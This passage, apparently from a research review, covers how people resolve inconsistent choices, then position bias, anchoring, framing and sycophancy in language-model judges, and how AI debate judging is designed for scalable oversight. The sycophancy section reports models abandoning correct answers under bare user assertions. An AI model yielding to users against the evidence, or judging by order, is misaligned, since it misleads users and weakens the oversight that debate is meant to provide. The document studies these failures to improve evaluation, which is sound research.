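The conflict is easier to see if each gamble is described as a lottery with 100 tickets. In the first pair, 89 of the tickets pay $500,000 whichever gamble Savage picks, and in the second pair those 89 pay nothing. The other 11 tickets offer the same choice both times, either $500,000 on all 11 or $2.5 million on ten and nothing on one. Savage's own theory included the sure-thing principle, which says that outcomes that are the same either way should not affect a choice. By that principle, he should have chosen the $500,000 on all 11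 tickets both times or neither time. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020), in *Savage’s response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, recount that he reversed his second choice and wrote that he had "corrected an error", though he still felt drawn to his original answers.

### Reconsidering retirement investments

Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, tried the procedure on 596 Cornell University students, who made hypothetical investments that determined how much they could spend each year after age 65. In the basic problem, students imagined choosing at age 35 between a safe investment and a risky one, which led, depending on luck, to one of two further choices at age 50. The researchers presented all or part of this problem in seven ways. For example, one screen showed two gambles in stages, and another showed the same gambles with the chances already multiplied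 out. In the first version, 25% of students chose one of these gambles, compared with 43% in the second.

When a student's answers conflicted, the researchers showed both on a screen and asked whether the situations were different enough for different choices to make sense. Students who thought the answers should match then said which one better represented their preference, though they could still keep both answers or reverse both. The researchers also asked about a random quarter of the pairs that already matched, so about half of these screens contained no conflict.

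Two to four weeks later, 237 of the students returned and repeated the whole procedure. Across both sessions, this group made their answers match in 46.0% of conflicts, but changed only 1.9% of the pairs that already matched. From the start of the first session to the end of the second, conflicts fell from 22.4% of the possible number to 8.4%, and the share of students with no conflicts rose from 4% to 34%. When students' choices formed a circle, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, the researchers also let them rank the options. These circles fell from 38.1% of the possible number to 5.3%.

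One type of conflict did not become rarer, with a rate of 13.9% at the start and 14.2% at the end. In these cases, students chose differently at age 50 depending on whether they had earlier turned down the safe investment or had never faced that choice. Benjamin and colleagues suggest that this may be a real preference for some people, since an investor might judge later results against the guaranteed income they gave up. But students did not consistently become more cautious or more daring after turning it down, so the simple version of this explanation does not fit.

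The presentation was mostly neutral. However, the screen read "but in another question you chose" the other option, and Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that the word "but" hints at a mistake. They also gave matching options the same letters in every version, which may have suggested that students should choose the same letter each time.

### Endorsing a rule and then breaking it

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked people in advance whether they accepted the principles their choices might break, which the retirement study had not done. The 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, could win real money. They first saw general rules in which coloured circles stood for unknown gambles. Under one rule, someone who picks black from black, grey and white should also pick black when only black and grey are available. Participants decided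 whether to have the experimenters apply the rule for them or to make the choice themselves.

About 85% of participants accepted each of six standard rules. Only about 10% accepted the opposite rules, such as one that would give grey to the person who had picked black, so participants were not simply agreeing to whatever the experimenters offered.

They then chose between actual gambles, which the researchers had selected because earlier participants had broken the rules on them. Accepting a rule did not help people follow it. Those who had accepted a rule broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had not, a difference that was not significant. When people broke a rule they had accepted, they saw the rule next to their choices, with a note that following it would have meant choosing differently. They could drop the rule, change their choices, do both or do nothing.

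Nielsen and Rehbeck later ran a shorter online version with 500 people. It used only one standard rule, independence, which is closely related to the principle Savage broke. Under independence, mixing two gambles with the same third gamble should not reverse a preference between them. The table shows how people dealt with each conflict.

| Rule that people accepted and broke | Conflicts | Left as it was | Dropped the rule | Changed choices to fit | Other |
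|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six standard rules, laboratory | 468 | 37% | 13% | 47% | 3% |
| Their opposites, laboratory | 124 | 33% | 35% | 20% | 11% |
| Independence, online | 471 | 40% | 24% | 31% | 5% |
| Opposite of independence, online | 216 | 41% | 22% | 31% | 6% |

In the laboratory, people who broke a standard rule were more than three times as likely to change their choices as to drop the rule, but this varied a lot between rules. For the rule about black, grey and white, they changed their choices in 78% of conflicts. Some of those gambles included a clearly worse decoy, so the result is some evidence that showing people the conflict can correct the attraction effect. For independence, they changed their choices in only 34% of conflicts and left 47% unresolved.

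The most popular rule was to prefer a gamble that offers at least as good a chance of reaching every prize level. People changed their choices to fit it in only 29% of conflicts. It seems unlikely that so many people had reconsidered and decided they wanted the worse gamble. Nielsen and Rehbeck point out that this rule and independence both involve mixtures of chances, so people may have had trouble seeing how their choices broke these rules.

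Some people may also have left conflicts unresolved because they were tired. Participants left 31% of conflicts unresolved the first time they faced one for a given rule and 40% the last time, though this difference could be due to chance. In another version, in which turning down a rule cost $1 and people faced more conflicts, the figure rose from 33% to 65%. So people have not always considered and accepted the conflicts they leave unresolved.

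### Why earlier experiments disagreed

In two older experiments, researchers explained the principles to people directly and got quite different results. In 1968, Kenneth MacCrimmon asked business executives to make choices and read arguments for and against five principles of decision theory, then discussed the principles with them for about half an hour. According to Benjamin and colleagues, most of the executives' choices followed the principles either from the start or after the discussion.

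In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky took the less personal approach of giving people arguments to read. In their first experiment, 29 people answered a version of Allais's problem, read an argument for answering the other way and then chose again. Few changed their answers, and the most common pattern still broke the sure-thing principle. In a second experiment, participants read arguments on both sides before choosing. They rated the argument against the principle as more convincing, but in Allais's problem most of them then followed the principle.

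Social pressure could explain part of the difference. Defending an unusual choice to an expert for half an hour is harder than ignoring a paragraph of text, and several later researchers worried that MacCrimmon had unintentionally steered the executives. Slovic and Tversky also gave participants a respectable reason to break the principle. Someone who passes up a certain $500,000 and wins nothing may regret it much more than someone who already had an 89% chance of winning nothing.

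Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants saw no such reasons. Benjamin and colleagues suspect that a simple abstract rule is attractive partly because it does not bring to mind the cases in which a person might want to break it. But Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants had accepted the rule themselves, so a change of mind was less likely to be deference to an expert's argument.

The difficulty of the task also matters. Benjamin and colleagues divided independence into six smaller principles that students could understand without an explanation, and the students supported most of them. They may have done so because they finally understood what they were agreeing to. But someone who approves each small step might still object to the conclusion if they saw it whole, as many of Slovic and Tversky's participants did.

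### Is the revised answer the real preference?

Benjamin and colleagues assume that revised answers are closer to what people would want if they had thought it through and made no errors. The economist Itzhak Gilboa goes further and defines a person's behaviour as rational if they would not want to change it after seeing it analysed. On either view, a revised answer should count for more than the original.

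Dietrich and colleagues object that a conflict between answers does not show which one is wrong. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, reversing any one of these preferences would make the set consistent. To call a particular answer an error, researchers would need evidence that something went wrong when the person formed it.

The students' own explanations support both sides. For 46% of the answers they revised, they said their first choice had been a mistake, which fits the idea that the revision recovered a preference they already had. For 38%, they said that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues count this as deliberation helping students understand their preferences, but the procedure could equally have given them a new preference, and a different series of questions might have given them another.

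People may also revise because they want to look consistent. The 1.9% figure for matching pairs does not rule this out. It shows that students did not change answers merely because someone asked about them. But those screens told students that they had chosen the same way both times, so anyone who wanted to look consistent would have left the answers alone.

The opposite rules are a better test, because hardly anyone has a good reason to follow them. In the laboratory, people who had accepted an opposite rule and broken it changed their choices to fit it in 20% of conflicts, compared with 47% for the standard rules. Some people apparently follow a bad rule to resolve a conflict, but the quality of the rule still made a large difference.

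Online participants changed their choices in 31% of conflicts with independence and in the same share of conflicts with its opposite. Nielsen and Rehbeck attribute this partly to noisier answers from less attentive participants, and independence is also the most complicated of their rules. Even so, the online revisions for independence are weak evidence of what people really preferred.

More reflective participants were also no more likely to change their choices to fit the rule. Online participants who scored below average on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers changed their choices to fit independence in 36% of conflicts and dropped the rule in 17%. Those who scored above average were about equally likely to do either (27% and 30%). This is only a correlation, but it suggests that careful thought is not the main reason people revise towards the rule.

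People may also keep whichever answer they see first. Benjamin and colleagues randomised which answer appeared at the top of the screen, so a preference for the top one would not consistently favour one description. That preference could still determine an individual student's final answer, and they do not report whether students chose the top answer more often. In the original choices, turning the diagrams upside down made almost no difference, which is mildly reassuring.

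Stronger evidence comes from the second session, in which the questions and screens appeared in a new random arrangement. Among students who faced the same amounts of money both times, original choices matched across the two sessions 72.5% of the time and revised choices 77.7%. If students had resolved their conflicts arbitrarily, agreement should not have risen. The improvement is small, though, and revised choices still differed between sessions more than a fifth of the time.

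Finally, people might compromise. The students mostly chose between two options, so they could not pick a middle answer, but a judge who gives ratings could. Suppose a judge would give screening 70% of the hospital's funds under one description and 40% under another, and chooses 55% after seeing the conflict. The answers now match, but the judge may only have averaged two numbers that both depended on the wording.

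Benjamin and colleagues describe two studies in which some people read about lives saved, some about lives lost and some about both. Among those who read both, the share choosing the risky option fell between the shares in the other two groups. Druckman, who ran one of the studies in 2001, treated this middle share as a measure of preferences unaffected by framing. McNeil, Pauker and Tversky, who ran the other, claimed only that the combined version might be more helpful because it draws attention to both the good and bad sides. Their caution seems right, since the share could also fall in the middle without any individual compromising, if some people followed one wording and the rest followed the other.

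Benjamin and colleagues looked for a clearest description among their seven and did not find one. Trusting the answers to such a description might have avoided the problem. To the researchers' surprise, students did not tend to revise towards the answers they had given to the simpler versions. Benjamin and colleagues suggest that future experiments ask people whether they want to change a revised answer back to the original. If many did, there would be much less reason to treat the revised answers as authoritative.

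### Learning from people who are not swayed

People can revise inconsistent choices only if they have answered both versions of a question. This is awkward for order effects, because a judge who has heard a debate in one order cannot hear it fresh in the other. Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Revealed-Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, show how to learn something about preferences when each person answers only once. Their definition of a frame includes the order of the options as well as their wording.

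The 2018 version of their article gives the example of a company that wants to use its customers' data. Suppose 40% of customers allow this when they have to opt in, and 65% allow it when they have to opt out. If the default only ever pulls people towards itself, the 40% who opted in despite the default would also have allowed it under the opt-out policy. Similarly, the 35% who opted out would have refused under either policy. The remaining 25% choose whatever the default is. Of the 75% whose choice doesn't depend on the default, about 53% (40 out of 75) want to share their data.

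The same calculation works for the invented debate in which 60% of judges favour side A when it speaks first and 48% do when it speaks second. If order only ever helps the first speaker, 48% of judges favour side A in either order and 40% favour side B in either order. Among the judges not swayed by order, therefore, about 55% favour side A.

The method rests on several assumptions. Researchers must assign people to the two versions at random, or in some other way unrelated to their choices. Consistent choices must reflect what people want, which fails if someone makes the same mistake under both versions. The frame must also push everyone it affects in the same direction. The debate would violate this last assumption if the 12-point gap came from 30% of judges following the first speaker and 18% following the last. Then only 30% would favour side A in both orders and 22% would favour side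 B, so the method would greatly overestimate how many judges are unaffected by order.

The calculation also doesn't show what the swayed people want. In the privacy example, none, some or all of the 25% might prefer to share their data, so the proportion of all customers who prefer sharing could be from 40% to 65%. To narrow this range, researchers can assume that swayed and unswayed people who are similar in age, income and so on have similar preferences. They can also vary something that affects only how easily people are swayed, such as time pressure, and see how the results change.

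The assumption of similar preferences can easily be wrong. In a study of enrolment in a company pension plan, Goldin and Reck found a strong relationship between employees' sensitivity to the default and their preference for enrolling. Judges swayed by speaking order may likewise differ from other judges, for example because they find the two sides more evenly matched. Goldin and Reck also assume that everyone prefers one option to the other. If a swayed judge's values leave the question open, that judge has no underlying preference for the method to find.

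### Moral and political questions

This research is at an early stage, even for decisions about risk. According to *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026), only a handful of experiments since 2010 have tested whether people break rules of rational choice by mistake or on purpose. The main reconciliation experiments described here used gambles and investments, not moral or political disputes. Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest using their method to study social choice rules, which combine many people's preferences into a single decision, but did not test this. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's trolley experiments concerned moral judgments but did not ask people to resolve conflicts between their answers.

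Results about gambles may not carry over to moral questions, because people can reasonably disagree about whether two moral questions are the same, while a student can check by multiplication that two retirement gambles are. A judge might favour screening when asked how to save the most lives and treatment when asked which patients to turn away. On seeing the conflict, the judge could decide that one answer was a mistake, or that the first question left out the wrong of abandoning patients who are already ill. In the second case, the judge would have good reason to keep both answers, much as some students did after turning down a guaranteed income.

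Asking judges to endorse a principle first would not remove this difficulty. Suppose a judge agrees that every life counts equally and then chooses a programme that saves fewer but younger patients. The judge could change the verdict or qualify the principle, and moral philosophers regularly do both. Researchers could count how many judges did each, but they would need to examine the judges' reasons to tell whether the revision had improved the verdict.

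## Whether the remedies work on AI judges

Researchers can restart a language model with no record of what it has read, so unlike a person, it can judge the same debate afresh in each order. They can therefore see how order affects each verdict, instead of comparing two groups of judges. Models are also cheap enough to run on thousands of cases, and researchers have used them to test several remedies that resemble those designed for people.

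### How large the bias is

A model judge usually reads a question and two answers, then picks the better one. If it favours an answer because of where it appears, it has position bias, the counterpart of an order effect in people. Researchers measure this by presenting each pair in both orders. They may report the flip rate, which is the share of pairs where swapping the order changes the winner, or how far the win rate of the answer shown first is from 50%.

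Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured the departure from 50% in 21 models. It was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B, a small model. Ties aside, the order gap is twice this figure, because one position loses whatever the other gains, so Qwen's order gap was about 38 points. Norman and colleagues had predicted that three models built to reason before answering would all stay below 5 points, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro did.

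Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash were among the most biased judges even though they gave almost the same verdicts when they judged the same material again. Repeating a question in the same order therefore doesn't test a model for position bias.

Like people, AI judges can show a small order gap even when many of their verdicts flip. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four models compare 1,200 pairs of summaries of science articles. When the article came before the summaries, GPT-4o-mini chose whichever summary came first in both orders for 10.7% of pairs, and whichever came second for 17.3%. Its verdict therefore flipped on 28% of pairs, but the order gap was less than 7 points because flips in opposite directions partly cancelled out. Across the four models and two layouts, flip rates ranged from 24% for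 GPT-OSS-120b to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1.

The layout of the prompt largely determined the direction of the bias. DeepSeek-V3.1 chose whichever summary came first, in both orders, for 52% of pairs when the article came before the summaries and for 7% when the article came after them. In seven of the eight combinations of model and layout, the model favoured the summary next to the article. AI judges, like Qiao and Lagnado's mock jurors, may have no single order bias to correct.

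Position bias also depends on the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 departed from 50% by only 4.1 points in Norman and colleagues' test, but *BayesJudge* (2026) found that the same model strongly favoured the second position when judging summaries. Of the 908 comparisons that showed bias, it chose the second-placed summary both times in 794 and the first-placed summary both times in one. Asking for a score instead of a choice does not avoid order effects. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that six judges' scores for a single text depended on the order in which the prompt listed the possible scores.

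*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that position bias is strongest when the two answers are close in quality, so debates about values may be an especially difficult case. Zarei and colleagues found that the summaries in flipped pairs were hardly more alike than those in other pairs, but they compared wording and structure, and two speeches can differ greatly in both and still be equally good.

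Human judges of AI debates may be no better than AI judges at resisting order effects. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people read debates between models about detective stories. The judges picked the real culprit 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. However, the study used only four stories, and each always had the same speaking order, so the difference could partly reflect which stories were harder.

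### Judging in both orders

The usual correction is to judge each pair in both orders and average the results. Suppose a model gives side A a 0.70 chance of having the better case when A's speech comes first and 0.50 when it comes second. The average is 0.60. If coming first adds 0.10 to either side's chance, the model would have given 0.60 without the bias, because side A gains 0.10 in one order and loses 0.10 in the other.

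The average is wrong if position helps the two sides unequally. If coming first adds 0.20 for side A but nothing for side B, side A's unbiased figure is 0.50. Averaging also does not remove bias that is the same in both orders. If 0.15 of side A's support comes only from the length of its speech, its two figures without that advantage would be 0.55 and 0.35. Their average is 0.45, so side B would win.

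Length seems to matter in some tasks. In Zarei and colleagues' experiment, the longer summary won 74% of decided comparisons, and 57% after the researchers made the summaries nearly equal in length. Norman and colleagues found almost no relationship between length and verdicts in their test.

Even when the average across the two orders picks the right side, a large bias can make a clear preference look like a close call. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, found that surface features such as position influenced models most when they were nearly undecided. In Huang's formula for this pattern, the bias multiplies or divides the odds. A judge that would give side A 73% without any bias has odds of about 2.7 to one. If position multiplies those odds by 20 in one order and divides them by 20 in the other, the judge gives side A 98% and then 12%, for an average of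 55%.

If the model names only a winner, its verdicts in the two orders either agree or cancel out. With DeepSeek-V3.1's flip rate of 53%, more than half of the comparisons would end in a tie. The verdicts that survive the swap rarely contradict one another. Zarei and colleagues examined sets of three summaries for which a judge gave the same verdict in both orders on every pair, and found circular preferences in at most 1.7% of these sets.

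Debates are harder to reverse than pairs of summaries, because the speaking order also affects the debaters. *When Order Matters* (2026) studied groups of models that discussed a question in turn. When a strong model spoke first rather than last, it had more influence on the group's answer, and the group was more accurate. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), a neutral, a Republican and a Democratic agent debated in all six speaking orders. When the Republican or the Democrat spoke first, all the agents leaned towards that agent early on, though the difference between speaking orders tended to fade by the closing remarks.

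Researchers can hold a debate twice, with each side going first once, and average the verdicts. But averaging cannot separate the judge's bias from the effect of the speeches, or restore an argument that a debater dropped because of what the other side had said.

For people, the nearest equivalent is to average the verdicts of two separate groups, because one person who judges both versions may repeat the first answer, as the more thoughtful students in LeBoeuf and Shafir's study often did. A model that starts afresh has no earlier answer to repeat. But two runs of one model share all its other biases, so they are not independent opinions.

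### Warnings and prompts to reconsider

Researchers have also tried to prevent bias with instructions. *Could you be wrong* (2025) prompts a model to question its own answer, which is the closest counterpart to considering the opposite. Nobody appears to have tested whether such a prompt reduces the effect of order on a judge that reads two opposing speeches.

There is better evidence on warnings. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score texts from 0 to 5. Some prompts included a note saying that the text was a revision and giving its supposed score from an earlier evaluation. This score was a random number below 4, so it contained no information about the text. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores when they saw the note, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores fell the most, by 0.71 points.

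The researchers then tested two remedies on GPT-4.1 as it scored one summary. They prompted it either to analyse each criterion before scoring or to disregard earlier scores.

| Prompt | Score without the note | Score with the note | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.25 | 3.82 | -0.43 |
| Reason first | 4.46 | 3.83 | -0.63 |
| Warning | 4.50 | 4.04 | -0.46 |

Neither remedy reduced the effect, and reasoning first increased it by almost half. The warning raised scores both with and without the note, and the note made as much difference as it did under the standard prompt. That overall rise explains why the warned model's 4.04 is closer to the original 4.25 than the standard prompt's 3.82 is.

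The warning worked better in a second task, where GPT-4.1 checked 219 messages from marketing campaigns against a company's rules. With the standard prompt, seeing a wrong earlier label cut its accuracy from 76% to 68%. With the warning, its accuracy was 74% whether or not it saw a wrong label.

Instructions can also reduce one bias while making another worse. *CogBias* (2026) reports that debiasing instructions raised three models' average accuracy on framing questions from 17.7% to 24.3%. On questions about hyperbolic discounting, the tendency to overvalue immediate rewards, accuracy fell from 42.8% to 21.8%. It also fell on questions about the halo effect, the tendency to let one good quality influence judgments of other qualities. *CogBias* suggests that the instructions may interfere with rules of thumb that usually give the right answer. A general instruction to avoid bias could therefore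 make a debate judge worse overall.

### Reasoning before the verdict

Studies of reasoning disagree, partly because they test different things. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found that reasoning models' performance depended less than other models' on where the relevant document appeared in a long prompt. That task involves finding information rather than weighing two cases. In *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025), which is closer to judging AI debates, models ranked the arguments in online debates. Their performance depended on how early an argument appeared, but less so when they were given worked examples that included reasoning.

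In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), by contrast, writing an explanation before choosing made position bias much worse in three small models. For Llama 3.1 8B, the estimated bias rose from 0.17 to 2.63, where 0 means no bias. In a fourth model, Qwen 3 8B, it went from 0.31 to -1.14, a larger bias in the opposite direction. The paper suggests that the written reasoning may justify a choice that position has already influenced, much as people asked to explain a choice mostly repeat what the wording suggested to them.

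Evidence on anchoring is also mixed. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) found that no remedy removed anchoring, but reasoning reduced it the most. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) found that the reasoning version of a model was never less biased than the non-reasoning version. Asking models to restate the anchor before answering lowered anchoring on all five test questions, but the reduction was modest and not statistically significant, and anchoring increased in DeepSeek-V3.

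Zarei and colleagues report the most encouraging result for order effects. Their AI judges compared pairs of summaries on four criteria, including coherence and informativeness. Some judges wrote an analysis of the summaries first, and some could declare a tie. The researchers counted an inconsistency whenever swapping the summaries' order changed the winner or turned a win into a tie. Requiring the analysis and allowing ties together cut inconsistencies by 44% to 65% in every combination of model and layout. Either measure alone sometimes increased them.

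This improvement is smaller than it looks because the baseline was poor. Splitting the question into four criteria had itself made most judges less consistent. When the summaries came before the article, GPT-4o-mini was inconsistent on 46% of pairs when simply asked to name the better summary, 82% with separate criteria, and 36% with both measures added. With the other layout, it was inconsistent more often with both measures (36%) than with the simple question (28%).

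Many of the consistent verdicts were ties. With both measures, the judges called the summaries equal in both orders 51% to 67% of the time, and consistently chose a winner only 9% to 29% of the time. In a debate about values, a tie may be the right verdict if neither side has the better case, but the judge could also be avoiding a difficult comparison. Researchers should therefore report how often the judge picks a winner as well as how consistent it is.

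### Wording and moral judgments

Models can be far more sensitive than people to the wording of a moral question. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared 285 Americans with GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the models tended to answer "no" even when rewording had reversed what "no" meant. A judge with this bias might say "no" both when asked whether a hospital should pay for screening and when asked whether it should refuse to pay. Kapetanovic and colleagues put the shift in answers at 45% for models and 5% for people.

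The models also favoured inaction more than people did. Averaging over both speaking orders would not correct this, because the side arguing for inaction would benefit in each.

Formatting can matter too. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)".

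Huang tested ten newer models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families to find out what causes such shifts. In a yes-or-no question, "yes" is a particular word, has a position in the list of options and expresses a verdict in favour, and any of these could affect a model's answer. Huang varied them separately in 20 moral dilemmas. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a bias towards "no" of 0.91, on a scale where 1 would mean answering "no" to every version. The word itself accounted for 0.70 of the 0.91, and its position for 0.21.

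The answers of GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning barely shifted when the question changed from approving of an action to opposing it, so an ordinary test would have found almost no bias. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels and balanced their positions, the model favoured whichever verdict affirmed the question, with a pull of 0.42. In the ordinary test, a pull towards the word "no" may have cancelled out this bias. Two biases can therefore cancel each other out even in a test that presents every question both ways.

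More reasoning reduced some of these biases but not others. It cut GPT-5.6-Luna's bias towards the affirmative verdict to 0.22. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning almost removed the effect of position but left the effect of the word.

A different remedy worked better. Huang let models state their decisions in their own words and had a separate model record which option each had chosen. Recording models from two families agreed on 99.3% of the responses they both scored, and the recorded decisions were close to the views the models expressed in numerical ratings. This method avoids biases in how a model gives its answer, but it does not address framing in the case itself, such as describing patients as saved or dead, because Huang never changed the text of the dilemmas.

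*DeFrame* (2026) tests a remedy for the effects of question wording. The model answers a question, rewrites it with the opposite framing, draws up guidelines for a fair answer and revises its first response. This makes the model consider the opposite framing, which people usually fail to do when told to reflect. *DeFrame* reports that the procedure reduced differences between framings. However, it was designed to reduce social bias, and the guidelines may have contributed as much as the rewriting.

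### Agreeing with a stated view

Sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with their users, resembles the conformity of people who know their evaluator's opinion. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) tested eight models on multiple-choice questions. After a model answered, it received an argument for a different answer, either as a reply from the user or side by side with its original answer, so that it could judge between the two.

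Seven of the eight models accepted the same argument more often when the user gave it as a reply than when the model judged the two answers side by side. Llama 3.3 70B switched to the new answer 86% of the time after a reply and 57% of the time in the side-by-side comparison. For GPT-4.1, the rates were 36% and 27%. GPT-4o-mini was the exception, at 38% and 46%.

Models switched answers more often when the user merely asserted what the answer should be (85% of the time on average) than when the user gave a full argument (56%). Bare assertions led them to give up 76% of their correct answers. The models dated from 2024 and 2025 and were answering questions with known answers, so newer models judging questions about values may behave differently.

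The models resemble people only partly. Tetlock and colleagues' students defended positions they had already stated, but Kim and Khashabi's models often gave theirs up. A model that gives a verdict after the first speech may therefore be more likely to yield to the second speaker than to defend that verdict, especially if the second speech is presented as a reply to the verdict. Kim and Khashabi recommend having the model evaluate both answers in a new session. In a debate, this would mean giving the judge the whole transcript at once, without showing it any earlier verdict.

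The evaluator's opinion is also easier to hide from a model than from a person. Wilks's auditors could not forget what their supervising partner had said, but researchers can delete an earlier score or opinion from a model's prompt. Kapetanovic and colleagues consider this the most direct safeguard. However, deleting text does not remove preferences that a model acquired in training. Cheung and colleagues found strong biases towards "no" and towards inaction in the version of Llama 3.1 trained to be a chatbot, but not in the version without that training.

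## Building the remedies into the judging of an AI debate

Researchers who run debate experiments have to decide who speaks when, how often judges give ratings and whether judges must explain their verdicts. Some of these choices resemble remedies that psychologists have tested. Most were part of the set-up rather than something the experiments tested, so the results show that debate can work with them in place but not that they helped.

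### What debate experiments have done

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), human debaters, including 12 members of a university debate team, argued over questions about science-fiction stories that the judge had not read. The debaters wrote their opening statements at the same time and then took turns. Before the debate and in every round, the judge gave a probability for each answer, which the debaters could see. Judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, where they questioned a single expert who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

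The judges earned an hourly wage regardless of what they decided, but a leaderboard ranked them by a score that rewarded confidence in the right answer. They also learned the right answer after each debate. Every judge had both the leaderboard and the feedback, so it is unclear how much either contributed.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models, which wrote all their speeches simultaneously. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after a consultancy and 60% without help. The judges received no feedback after training. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues used models as judges too, which made it easy to compare several versions of the procedure.

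Judges of these stories had little reason to favour either answer beforehand. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, instead recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge factual claims about the disease. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debates and went from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancies. Judges in both conditions gave a verdict and confidence rating beforehand and wrote a justification at the end, so these steps cannot explain why debate did better.

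Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. Among people who judged a debate individually, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. They started below the 50% expected from guessing, so they finished only 7.6 percentage points above chance. When groups voted, with votes weighted by confidence, 65.3% of the groups were right. Among model judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that was not statistically significant.

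The table shows which features of the judging these researchers compared directly.

| Feature | Compared by | Judges | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous or alternating speeches | Kenton and colleagues (2024) | Models | No significant difference in accuracy |
| One speaking order or both | Kenton and colleagues (2024) | Models | No significant difference in average accuracy |
| Reasoning before the verdict | Kenton and colleagues (2024) | Models | No benefit, and sometimes lower accuracy |
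| Questions from the judge | Khan and colleagues | People | Same accuracy |
| Discussion among judges | Carro and colleagues (2026) | People | No further gain |

The first two results are weaker evidence about order effects than they seem. If the right answer comes first half the time, a judge who leans towards the first speaker gains accuracy in some debates and loses about as much in others, so average accuracy can stay the same however strong the bias is. Kenton and colleagues did find that their judges often favoured one position, and more so in debates than in other procedures.

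Recent work still concentrates on questions with known answers. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), for example, tests debate only where researchers can check the answer. The closest experiment to a debate about values is in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), which used 145 moral dilemmas and questions of opinion. When the speeches alternated, the judge model favoured the second speaker in all but one pairing of debaters.

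That judge also picked the same side of a question about 85% of the time, whichever models were debating. Carro and colleagues suspect that its own opinions played a large part. But some of the dilemmas had one side that was much easier to defend, which would also make verdicts agree.

None of these studies tested early accountability, written counterarguments, restated questions or a second look at conflicting answers, so the evidence for using them has to come from psychology.

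### A proposed ban, step by step

Suppose a city council has to decide whether to ban the police from using live facial recognition, in which cameras compare the faces of passers-by with a list of wanted and missing people. One AI debater argues for the ban and another against it. Several people judge the debate separately, and an evaluator appointed by the council reviews their decisions.

Before the debate, the judges learn that the evaluator will ask how they weighed the two sides and wants an accurate account of both. Nobody tells the judges or the debaters what the evaluator thinks about the cameras. The judges learn about the questioning in advance because, in Tetlock's murder-trial experiment, accountability removed primacy only if people knew about it before they saw the evidence. Applying that finding here is a large extrapolation, since the experiment used one invented crime and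 this debate is about how much privacy is worth. The judges also learn that some of what they hear may be irrelevant, although a similar warning did not prevent dilution among the students in Tetlock and Boettger's study.

The debaters then write three rounds of speeches. They write each round at the same time, seeing only the earlier rounds, so the council can show half the judges the speech for the ban first and the other half the speech against it first. If order simply helps whoever comes first, its effects on the two halves will roughly cancel out when the council counts the votes. The second-speaker advantage in Carro and colleagues' moral debates supports this choice fairly directly for model judges, but no people judged those debates. A drawback of simultaneous speeches is that neither debater can answer what the other says in the last round.

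All the judges read all three rounds. Of the debates that judges got wrong in Michael and colleagues' study, 25% had ended after one round because the judge chose to stop, which left no chance to rebut a false claim. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring an extra round but did not test this.

The judges give no ratings during the debate, because Qiao and Lagnado's mock jurors gave too much weight to the latest evidence when they made a judgment after every piece. After the last speech, each judge records which side they lean towards. Neither the debaters nor the evaluator will see this record, because in Tetlock and colleagues' policy experiment, stating an opinion first led to simpler thinking only among students who expected to justify it. The comparison is imperfect because the students who stayed anonymous never had to justify anything, whereas these judges will have to defend their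 final verdict.

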